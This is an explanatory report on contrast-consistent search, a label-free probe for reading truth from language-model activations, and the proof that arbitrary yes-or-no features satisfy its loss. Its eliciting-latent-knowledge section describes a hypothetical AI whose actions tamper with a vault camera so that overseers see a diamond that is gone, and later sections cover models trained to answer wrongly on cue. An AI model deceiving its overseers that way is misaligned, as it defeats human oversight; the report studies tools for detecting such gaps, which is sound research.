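# Contrast-consistent search and the objection that its consistency test fits arbitrary features

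## Why look for truth inside a model without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for reading answers to yes-or-no questions from a language model's internal computations, without using the model's output text or an answer key. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet this requirement as CCS formulates it. They also showed experimentally that the search often finds something other than truth.

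Both papers stem from the worry that a model may hold correct information that its answers do not express. Researchers call this latent knowledge.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A researcher can feed in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and record the last token's activations at a middle layer, then do the same with "Are cats mammals? No" to get a second list.

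Suppose each list had only three numbers, (2, 1, 3) for the "Yes" text and (−1, 0, 3) for the "No" text. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number. With the weights (1, 0.5, 0), the "Yes" text scores 1×2 + 0.5×1 + 0×3 = 2.5 and the "No" text scores −1. Calculating these scores is called projecting the activations onto the direction. Researchers usually turn a score *s* into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^−*s*), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here the probabilities are about 0.92 and 0.27.

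A linear probe is a small classifier of this kind, p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b), where φ(x) stands for the activations, θ for the weights and b for a constant. Training the probe changes θ and b but not the language model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers fit similar classifiers to brain scans to decode what a brain represents at a given moment. Unlike with a brain, researchers can measure every artificial neuron in a language model exactly.

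In supervised training, an algorithm adjusts the probe's weights until its probabilities match the labels on many statements marked true or false. In unsupervised training, the algorithm instead adjusts the weights to satisfy some criterion that it can compute from the activations alone.

Probes trained with labels do well on plain facts. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes work by Bürger and colleagues, who classified unambiguous truths and falsehoods with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, after some processing of the activations. More recently, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports that, on material held out from training, a probe ranked a true statement above a false one 94.7% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 96.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, where chance would be 50%.

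A linear probe that reads a single token can still miss a lot of information. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), linear probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 31.85% accuracy while the model was still reasoning. Probes that combined information from many tokens reached 87.98%.

High accuracy also doesn't show which property the probe detects. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. For example, "Cats are mammals" is true, but it is also something people are likely to write and accept, so a probe could classify it correctly without tracking truth.

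### Where labels run out

Burns and colleagues look for truth in a model's activations rather than its answers because, they argue, the usual ways of training a model do not aim at truth. A model that learns to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions. A chatbot trained to keep users engaged may produce text that is compelling but false. Rewarding answers that look true to raters also rewards errors the raters miss. Burns and colleagues do not expect larger models to fix this, because the fault lies in the training objective. By 2026 there was evidence for parts of this argument. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which training on human ratings made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

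For a question about cats and mammals, people can write down the right answers and train the model on them. This stops working when the model outperforms the people writing the answers, as already happens on some tasks. For example, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely the man's. Five human annotators got about 60% right on the test questions. A Llama model reached 80% with a label-free method that searches for labels that are consistent with each other and that the model can predict from one another. It also reached 80% with the true labels, which came from the bloggers' own profiles. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels gave worse results.

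The annotators in this experiment never ranked A above B and also B above A, so their labels were perfectly consistent, but the labels were often wrong.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. Their running example is an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many action sequences for one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences protect the diamond, but others tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after it is gone, and their predicted video looks just as good. The predictor could hardly forecast the doctored video correctly unless its computation took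 the tampering into account somewhere.

An obvious fix is to attach a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on simple scenes they can judge and hope that it will also answer correctly about scenes they can't judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that this training could produce.

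- A **direct reporter** (they call it the "direct translator") converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the direct reporter looks through those points for the diamond.
- A **human simulator** uses only the actions and the video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on scenes that people judge correctly, so the labels for those scenes cannot distinguish them. If a labeller makes a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake.

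Better labels are of limited help. If the person who planned the tampering labels the footage, a simulator of an ordinary viewer will get some labels wrong, because the planner knows things the viewer doesn't. But a simulator that draws every conclusion available from human concepts will match the planner's labels. It fails only when an attack exploits something that no human understands, such as the obscure fact about transistors that Christiano and colleagues imagine, and nobody could have labelled those cases.

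They also considered using consistency checks to rule out human simulators. A human simulator that judges each scene separately might report tampering in a scene where it is visible and deny it in a nearly identical scene where it is not, and training could penalise such mismatches. Their counterexample is a reporter that plays the "look consistent game" and picks whatever answers pass the checks. They called this argument "very far from watertight", and thought that some check might still give the direct reporter an advantage. They also set a strict standard, since they wanted a method that works however the predictor reasons. Such an argument shows that a human simulator could arise, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces one.

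### Truth, model belief and human belief

In the vault example, what is true, what the model believes, and what people believe can all differ, but a label on a benchmark question doesn't distinguish between them. "Believes" is shorthand here. Christiano and colleagues give informal signs of belief but don't define it. The main sign is that some feature of the model's computation tracks a fact in the world, and the model performs better at its task because of this. Farquhar and colleagues take a similarly pragmatic view, in which it is enough that something in the model's weights makes its predictions consistently successful.

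| Case | True answer | Model's belief | People's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the diamond still in the vault, after a hidden theft? | No | No | Yes |
| Is a popular misconception correct, if the model absorbed it too? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 81, for a model that is bad at sums? | Yes | No | Yes |

Most questions in any test that people can mark are like the one about cats, and a probe answers these correctly whichever of the three it reads. The hidden theft would distinguish a probe that reads the model's belief from one that reads people's belief, but the people who write the labels would get it wrong. In the other two cases, a probe that read the model's belief perfectly would be marked wrong, so a low score does not prove that a probe has failed to read the model's belief.

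The model's own mistakes also make it hard to train a probe directly on its beliefs. That would require labels for what the model knows, not what people know or think the model knows, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that nobody has a well-defined procedure for producing such labels.

There is some evidence that these distinctions show up in real activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately created a gap between output and knowledge by training 96 models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. In addition problems, for example, the first digit of Bob's sums was one too high. Probes fitted only on Alice's prompts still mostly gave correct answers on Bob's, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap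 between the truthful and the untruthful setting. That method used labels, however. The researchers had also trained the models on Alice's correct answers, so the signal may not be as clean for facts that nobody deliberately taught the model.

A model may represent human belief along a different direction from truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* includes a probe that separates falsehoods people of a past era believed from those they did not. Its direction was nearly at right angles to the truth probe's, so the two probes measure almost unrelated properties.

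What a model believes may change during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answer in a conversation, froze the probe, and tracked its reading after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer that the model kept. If that is typical, a claim about what the model believes may also need to specify the conversation and the point in it.

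### A weaker supervisor and a stronger student

The practical case for a label-free test is clearest when a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied a small-scale version of this, with a weak model in the role of the human. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, then compared it with the weak model and with a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. On language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the performance gap between those two models, and nearly 80% when an extra training term encouraged it to be confident even when it disagreed with its supervisor. But it also agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so it had copied some of the errors.

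A made-up example shows why this is hard to check without an answer key. Say the supervisor labels 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the student agrees with it on 85. The student must then share at least 15 of the supervisor's 30 errors. If it shares exactly 15, its 15 disagreements are all corrections and it gets 85 questions right. If it shares all 30, its disagreements are all new mistakes and it gets 55 right, even though the agreement rate is the same.

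OpenAI's researchers could settle such questions because they had kept the correct labels for evaluation. On language tasks, using those labels to choose when to stop training raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points over training to the end. Someone overseeing a model that knows more than any human would not have such labels. The copying may also get worse. Today's models were never trained specifically to imitate GPT-2, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, and human errors could be the easiest thing for them to learn.

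The overseer needs a property that distinguishes the truth and that anyone can check without already knowing it. The OpenAI paper lists consistency as a candidate. Work on label-free methods has gone beyond toy problems. Wen and colleagues used theirs to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and on average it matched one trained with human labels. But Canavan and colleagues tested a range of such methods on data designed to be difficult, including data where another feature stood out more than truth, and found none reliable.

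Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a feature inside a model that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. The hope was that few features besides truth fit this pattern, so the search would find the model's representation of truth. The objection is that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be made to fit the pattern. That includes what people believe, which, like the blog annotators' labels, can be consistent but wrong.

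## How contrast-consistent search works

Burns and colleagues released CCS in December 2022. It requires a list of yes-or-no questions and access to a language model's activations. It produces a linear probe that researchers can use to answer those questions and new ones like them.

### From questions to activations

A contrast pair is the same question written twice with opposite answers. Burns and colleagues give the example of a film review, "I loved this movie", followed by the question of whether its sentiment is positive or negative. One text ends with "positive" and the other with "negative". Any two answers work, not only "Yes" and "No", as long as exactly one is right. For news articles, the researchers paired the correct topic with a wrong one picked at random.

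They ran both texts through the model and recorded the activations of the last token, usually in the last layer. In a model that processes text from left to right, the tokens before the answer would be useless because their activations cannot depend on the answer and are therefore identical in both texts.

CCS can find a truth direction only if the activations contain one, meaning that a supervised probe on the same activations would reach high accuracy. The model must be able to evaluate whether a text is true, and it must do so while processing the text. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear exactly when these conditions hold.

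### Removing the answer word

The two texts in a pair differ in two obvious ways: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. The search could therefore find a feature that tracks the answer word instead of truth, since both are opposite within every pair.

In the earlier example, the activations were (2, 1, 3) for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and (−1, 0, 3) for the "No" text. Suppose the second number records only the answer word, so it is 1 in every "Yes" text and 0 in every "No" text. A probe with weights (0, 10, 0) and b = −5 then scores every "Yes" text at 5 and every "No" text at −5, giving probabilities of about 0.993 and 0.007. These add up to one and are very confident, but the probe would answer "Yes" to every question.

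Burns and colleagues deal with this by normalisation. They average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract this average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here x⁺ and x⁻ are the "Yes" and "No" texts, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two averages. If the averages in the example are (0.5, 1, 3) and (0.5, 0, 3), the cat pair becomes (1.5, 0, 0) and (−1.5, 0, 0). The second number is now zero in every text, so a weight on it has no effect. With the weights used earlier, (1, 0.5, 0), the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.27 before normalisation and are now about 0.82 and 0.18, which add up to one.

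The researchers also rescale the activations, but they consider this less important. Farquhar and colleagues say the trace of the answer word is only partly removed. Subtracting an average removes a shift that is the same for every question, but leaves any effect of the answer word that varies between questions.

Normalisation also works best when about half the correct answers are "Yes". If one activation number is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, and the correct answer is "Yes" for 90% of the questions, the "Yes" texts average 0.8 and the "No" texts −0.8. After these averages are subtracted, a question whose answer is "Yes" has the values 0.2 and −0.2, while one whose answer is "No" has −1.8 and 1.8. The signs are still right, but for 90% of the questions the values are now so close to zero that a little noise could flip them.

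Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by using labels to balance the answers in each dataset. Canavan and colleagues point out that no one can guarantee such a balance without labels. For example, most programs in a collection being checked for malicious code would probably be harmless.

### The two penalties

The probe has the same form as before but works on the normalised activations: p = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b). Each question therefore has two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "No" text is true. The CCS loss penalises them in two ways:

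- **Consistency:** (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))², which is the same as (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)². It is zero when the two probabilities add up to one.
- **Confidence:** (min{p⁺, p⁻})², the square of the smaller probability. It is zero when at least one of the two is zero.

The loss for a question is the sum of the two penalties, and the total loss is the average over all questions. The values for a few possible outputs are as follows.

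| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With only the consistency penalty, a probe could reach zero loss by setting all its weights to zero. It would then output 0.5 for every text, so the two outputs for each question would sum to 1. The confidence penalty adds 0.25 per question to this probe's loss. With only the confidence penalty, a probe could reach nearly zero loss by using a very negative b, which would make it output nearly 0 for every text. The consistency penalty adds about 1 per question to that probe's loss.

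Burns and colleagues also describe the confidence term as a second logical requirement, the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. But the term by itself only pushes one of the two probabilities to 0, and the consistency term pushes the other to 1.

The confidence term is flawed because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not probabilities near 1. This makes no difference when the two probabilities add up to one, because then one is near 0 exactly when the other is near 1. But when they don't, it can give equally inconsistent outputs different losses. For example, the total loss for (0.9, 0.9) is more than twice that for (0.1, 0.1).

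The same bias shows up in a probe that cannot distinguish between texts and outputs a constant k for all of them. Its loss is (2k − 1)² + k², which is lowest where the derivative, 10k − 4, is zero. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, gives the best constant as 0.4, rather than the 0.5 one might expect, with a loss of 0.20.

Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this downward bias, so they replaced the confidence term with (min{p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻})², which treats 0 and 1 alike. With this change, (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1) both have a loss of 0.65, and constant outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same loss as each other.

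Later work suggests that the confidence term plays a bigger role than the inventors of CCS described. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7b with each term removed in turn, using the symmetric version. On five datasets where full CCS averaged between 87% and 100% accuracy, the confidence term alone averaged between 81% and 100%, while the consistency term alone averaged between 60% and 70%.

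Schouten and Bloem tested whether the consistency-only probes had low accuracy because they had collapsed to 0.5. They blocked that solution without the confidence term, by fixing the length of the weight vector and excluding directions on which all the training activations project to zero. Average accuracy still stayed between 58% and 77%. They conclude that the confidence term also steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. This is a problem for the original argument, which relied on consistency to pick out truth.

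The confidence term probably worked alone because Schouten and Bloem's probes had no constant b. A probe can satisfy this term by outputting 0 everywhere, but only if all its scores are very negative. Normalised activations average zero, so without b the scores also average zero and cannot all be very negative.

Another complaint is that the confidence term penalises probabilities near 0.5 even when they are correct, as for "My next coin toss will land heads". In *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, Hänni, Laurito and colleagues proposed replacing this term with more logical constraints. For two statements P and Q, the probabilities of four combinations must add up to one: both true, only P true, only Q true, and neither true. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would fail because its total would be 2.

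### Training the probe and getting an answer

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss. Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from different starting points and keep the version with the lowest loss, a choice that also requires no labels.

The accuracy of CCS can depend heavily on the starting point. Schouten and Bloem tried 30 starting points for each dataset. On Amazon product reviews, accuracy was about 93% every time. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points when they used the answer token. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), 70 of 100 CCS runs reached at least 90% accuracy on generic questions.

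To answer a question, Burns and colleagues combine the two probabilities. Both p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are estimates of the chance that the answer is "Yes", so they take the average:

p̃ = ½(p⁺ + (1 − p⁻))

The answer is "Yes" if p̃ is above 0.5, assuming for now that high probabilities mean "true". For example, p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.4 give p̃ = 0.7.

The value p̃ is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. Because the sigmoid function increases with the score and b is the same for both texts, this happens exactly when θ·(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) is positive. The answer therefore depends only on the difference between the two activations, projected onto the probe's direction.

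A probe can therefore also answer correctly while being badly inconsistent. Outputs of 0.99 for a statement and 0.98 for its negation count as a "Yes", although they rate both as almost certainly true. Roger found similar inconsistency in practice. On questions not used in training, the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.20, which is the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything.

Burns and colleagues illustrated their method with a histogram of p̃ for training questions from COPA, a dataset about cause and effect. The values formed two clear groups. When Roger repeated the histogram on unseen questions, a bump appeared around 0.5, because the probe often rated both texts true or both false. Accuracy stayed high because the probe was usually more confident when it was right. Roger attributes the bump to overfitting, meaning that the probe had adapted to peculiarities of the training questions.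 A CCS probe can therefore be accurate without satisfying negation consistency on new questions.

### Which side is "true"

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the true text in every pair and 0.1 to the false one. Reversing the sign of b and of every weight turns each probability p into 1 − p, so the true text now gets 0.1 and the false one 0.9. The loss is 0.01 in both cases. CCS can sort the answers into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true.

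Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and reported the higher accuracy. As Roger notes, this extracts one bit of information from the test labels. Coin flips would gain little from this, averaging about 52% on 400 test questions, the usual number in their experiments. But a probe that gets 25% right would be reported as getting 75% right, so chance performance for a probe can be well above 50%. On some easy datasets, even untrained probes do well.

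Researchers still use labels to handle the problem. Wen and colleagues also reported the better of the two readings. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect made-up content in model outputs, keeps the original CCS loss and uses labels only to decide whether to flip the score. Those labels come from the training data, which is cleaner than deciding whether to flip it after seeing the test results.

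Burns and colleagues proposed a way to tell without labels which of a probe's two groups contains the true statements. If the groups correspond to truth and falsehood, then whenever the probe puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. Suppose the probe has separated "Cats are mammals" from "2 + 2 = 5". The sentence "Cats are mammals and 2 + 2 = 5" is false whichever part is false, so the group the probe puts it in must be the false group.

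They described this only in an appendix. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) used such conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised.

The trick depends on the model understanding the joined sentence and on the probe working for it too. *CCS on compound sentences* gives some reason to doubt this. In about 500 evaluations, probes trained on either simple or compound sentences generally did not transfer to the other kind in Llama 2 70B. They transferred somewhat in Llama 3 70B, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

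### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets and six language models released by other groups between 2019 and 2021. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting articles by topic, choosing the likelier ending of a story and answering questions about a passage. They took 1,000 questions from each dataset (500 from COPA), trained on 60% and tested on the rest. Because models can be sensitive to wording, they phrased each task in about nine different ways.

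The researchers compared CCS with a linear probe trained with labels, which they treated as an upper bound on accuracy, and with zero-shot prompting. Zero-shot prompting means asking the model directly, without worked examples, and taking whichever answer it gives the higher probability. Some models favour one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers also tested a calibrated version, shifting the threshold until half the predictions fell on each side. Calibration raised average zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%.

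| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The averages leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. On the other five models, CCS scored 4 percentage points higher than calibrated zero-shot, about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot and the probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues put the sampling error at no more than 0.8 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But nearly two thirds of the gain comes from T5, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse than asking the model directly.

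CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across wordings averaged 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

These numbers show that unlabelled activations contain usable information about the right answers. But 71% accuracy is far too low to rely on, and other label-free methods have since outperformed CCS. Wen and colleagues tested CCS on three harder benchmarks. Even with the best layer and the better of the two readings, it reached 67% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 63% on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 53% on Alpaca (judging which of two responses is better). Their label-free method reached 77%, 90.9% and 68%.

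Burns and colleagues tested whether the probe had found something more general than a quirk of each dataset, such as which of two answer words is more often correct. They trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including ones with different answer words. In most cases it did about as well as a probe trained on the target dataset. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly more than the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

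This is good evidence for a shared feature, but the researchers say they picked the better reading for each test set. If they did so here too, a probe that gave high scores to true texts in one dataset and to false texts in another would still count as having transferred.

Roger studied the same question by training a single probe on many datasets, using only those where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. The single probe was almost as accurate as separate probes for each dataset. Roger concludes that CCS finds some property the datasets share, but that nobody yet knows whether this property is what the model believes.

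CCS could instead be reading off the answer the model is about to give. To test this, Burns and colleagues set up a case where the model's output should contain little useful information. They took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in hidden words, hid none of the words, and put the label in the middle of the prompt, before the text of an Amazon review. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, while a zero-shot method based on the model's outputs reached 71.6%.

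### The misleading prefix

The experiment closest to the purpose of CCS tried to make models answer wrongly and checked whether the probe's answers would also become wrong. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd questions and answers before each prompt, in which life expectancy in the United States is 10 years and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model trained to continue text might then keep giving wrong answers even if it "knows" better.

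UnifiedQA produced the hoped-for result. Calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

UnifiedQA was the only one of the six models that the prefix hurt much. Zero-shot accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points for DeBERTa, T5 and T0, and it rose for RoBERTa and GPT-J. A method's robustness is hard to test where the outputs barely change. On DeBERTa, CCS accuracy fell from 78.5% to 75.4%, a larger drop than zero-shot's.

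It is also unclear why UnifiedQA did worse. Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come simply from an unfamiliar kind of prompt. They did find some sign of imitation on film reviews. The most likely outputs were "positive" and "negative" without the prefix, but many were numbers when the model was given the prefix, which included several numerical answers.

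CCS's performance also depended on which activations it used. The result above comes from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. When the researchers applied CCS to the decoder, which produces the output, the prefix reduced CCS's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as it reduced zero-shot accuracy. The encoder may therefore hold information about the right answer that the prefix doesn't disturb.

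None of these tests involved a model that deceives on purpose. Burns and colleagues knew of no existing way to evaluate that, and suggested that later work use lie detection as a stress test.

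## Why any yes-or-no property can reach zero loss

Burns and colleagues argued that CCS would find truth because few other features in a language model were likely to be consistent across negations. In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues responded with two theorems about the CCS loss. The proofs take only a few lines of algebra, but their implications for a real probe depend on what a linear probe can express and which solution training reaches.

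### A probe for the word "Are"

Let h be any property of a question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether the correct answer is "Yes", whether the question begins with "Are", or the result of a coin flip made for that question. Theorem 1 concerns the probe that gives the "Yes" text the probability h and the "No" text the probability 1 − h. This probe has zero loss, and its answer to every question is h.

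The proof substitutes p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h into the formulas:

- **Consistency:** (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² = (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0.
- **Confidence:** (min{h, 1 − h})² = 0, because h is 0 or 1 and so one of the two numbers is 0.
- **Answer:** p̃ = ½(h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h.

Here is the probe for "the question begins with Are" on four questions.

| Question | Correct answer | h | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer |
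|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are spiders insects? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is the Moon a star? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe gets two of the four questions right, no better than guessing, but its CCS loss is zero. A probe for any of the 16 possible ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, including the correct one, would also have zero loss. Training with labels would instead penalise the 15 that contain a wrong answer.

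A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe can only approach zero loss. With scores of 10 and −10 for the two texts, for example, the loss is about two billionths.

The probe in the theorem gives a high probability to a "Yes" text if the question begins with "Are", and to a "No" text if it doesn't, so it has to combine the property with the answer word. If it output h for both texts, "Are cats mammals?" would get the probabilities 1 and 1, and the consistency penalty would be 1.

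Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) made a related argument a few months earlier. For any statement x, the probability that x is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that x is false or not commonly believed, is 1. The same holds with any other property in place of "commonly believed", so a probe could track a combination of truth and another property and still be consistent.

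A probe can reach zero loss while measuring different properties in the two texts, because the CCS loss depends only on the two probabilities. For example, a true but obscure fact is not "true and commonly believed", and neither is its negation, which is false. A probe that measured this property in both texts would output 0 and 0 and incur a consistency penalty of 1. To avoid the penalty, it has to measure "false or not commonly believed" in the negated text.

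A probe for truth can even have a higher loss than a probe for an arbitrary property, because the confidence term penalises uncertainty. If a probe outputs 0.6 and 0.4 for a question the model is unsure about, its loss is 0.16, and Levinstein and Herrmann point out that outputting 0.99 and 0.01 would lower it. Whether a question begins with "Are" is never uncertain, so a probe for that property avoids this penalty.

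### The same loss with any answers

Trained probes don't reach zero loss in practice. Even so, Theorem 2 shows that if any function can serve as a probe, the probe for truth always has rivals with the same loss. Given any probe and any list of answers, we can build a new probe that gives those answers and has the same loss as the old one. For questions where the old probe already gives the chosen answer, the new probe keeps both probabilities. For the rest, it replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻.

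Farquhar and colleagues write this as p′ = p ⊕ (f ⊕ g), where f is the old probe's answer and g is the chosen one. Here ⊕ means "exclusive or", extended to probabilities by the rule a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a. The term f ⊕ g is 0 when f and g agree, which leaves p unchanged, and 1 when they differ, which turns p into 1 − p.

The key step is to show that flipping both probabilities leaves the loss unchanged. For the consistency penalty,

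((1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1)² = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)².

The proof needs the symmetrised version of the confidence penalty, (min{p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻})². Flipping swaps p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻, so the set of four numbers in the brackets and its minimum stay the same. Flipping also changes p̃ to 1 − p̃, which reverses the answer.

Suppose a fairly good probe gives "Are spiders insects?" the probabilities p⁺ = 0.2 and p⁻ = 0.7. Then p̃ is 0.25 and the answer is "No". Flipping the probe changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.3, so p̃ becomes 0.75 and the answer becomes "Yes". The consistency penalty stays at 0.01. The symmetrised confidence penalty stays at 0.04, because the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is still 0.2. The original confidence penalty would rise from 0.04 to 0.09, because the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻ rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

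The original loss can therefore differ between a probe and its flipped version, but only because it is biased towards low probabilities, and that bias has nothing to do with truth. The proof also doesn't cover the minor exception where p̃ is exactly 0.5, in which case flipping leaves it at 0.5 and the answer doesn't change.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems allow a probe to be any function from texts to probabilities, including a lookup table with an output for every text. CCS uses a linear probe, which is much more limited. The theorems don't prove that a linear probe could answer according to whether the question begins with "Are", or that training would find the necessary weights if they existed.

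According to Farquhar and colleagues, the probe that training finds depends on inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a method to one solution when many fit equally well. These biases could come from the prompt, the training algorithm or the language model. Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of them favours the model's knowledge.

### How much a linear probe can fit

The following derivation is original to this report. It shows that, with few enough questions, a linear probe can match almost any list of answers on its training data.

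Writing n questions with one prompt gives 2n normalised activations, n for the "Yes" texts and n for the "No" texts. Normalisation makes each set of n sum to zero. Suppose the activations obey no other linear relation, meaning that no other weighted sum of them is zero. This is possible only if each activation has at least 2n − 2 numbers.

If we leave out one text from each half, the remaining 2n − 2 activations are linearly independent, so for any scores we choose for them, some weights θ produce those scores. The scores in each half must sum to zero, which determines the scores of the two omitted texts. With b = 0, a linear probe can therefore produce any scores that sum to zero within each half.

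Now choose any labelling in which k questions have the answer "Yes" and the other n − k have the answer "No", with at least one of each. Assign these scores, where c is a positive number:

- If the label is "Yes", the "Yes" text scores c/k and the "No" text scores −c/k.
- If the label is "No", the "Yes" text scores −c/(n − k) and the "No" text scores c/(n − k).

The scores of the "Yes" texts sum to k × c/k − (n − k) × c/(n − k) = 0, and so do the scores of the "No" texts, so suitable weights exist. The two scores in each pair are negatives of each other, and σ(s) + σ(−s) = 1, so the consistency penalty is exactly zero. Making c larger brings the confidence penalty as close to zero as desired.

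The argument applies to every labelling except the two in which all the answers are the same. To answer "Yes" every time, the probe would have to score each "Yes" text above its "No" partner. The "Yes" total would then exceed the "No" total, but normalisation makes the totals equal.

Burns and colleagues used 600 training questions for most datasets. One of their models, GPT-J, has 4,096 activation numbers per token in each layer, and with one prompt the condition requires only 2 × 600 − 2 = 1,198. If the activations obey no extra linear relation, a linear probe can fit all but two of the 2⁶⁰⁰ (about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰) possible labellings. For example, if 400 questions are labelled "Yes" and 200 "No", some weights give the "Yes" text a score of 10 for each question labelled "Yes" and −20 for each labelled "No". The "No" texts get the opposite scores, and the average loss is between one and two billionths.

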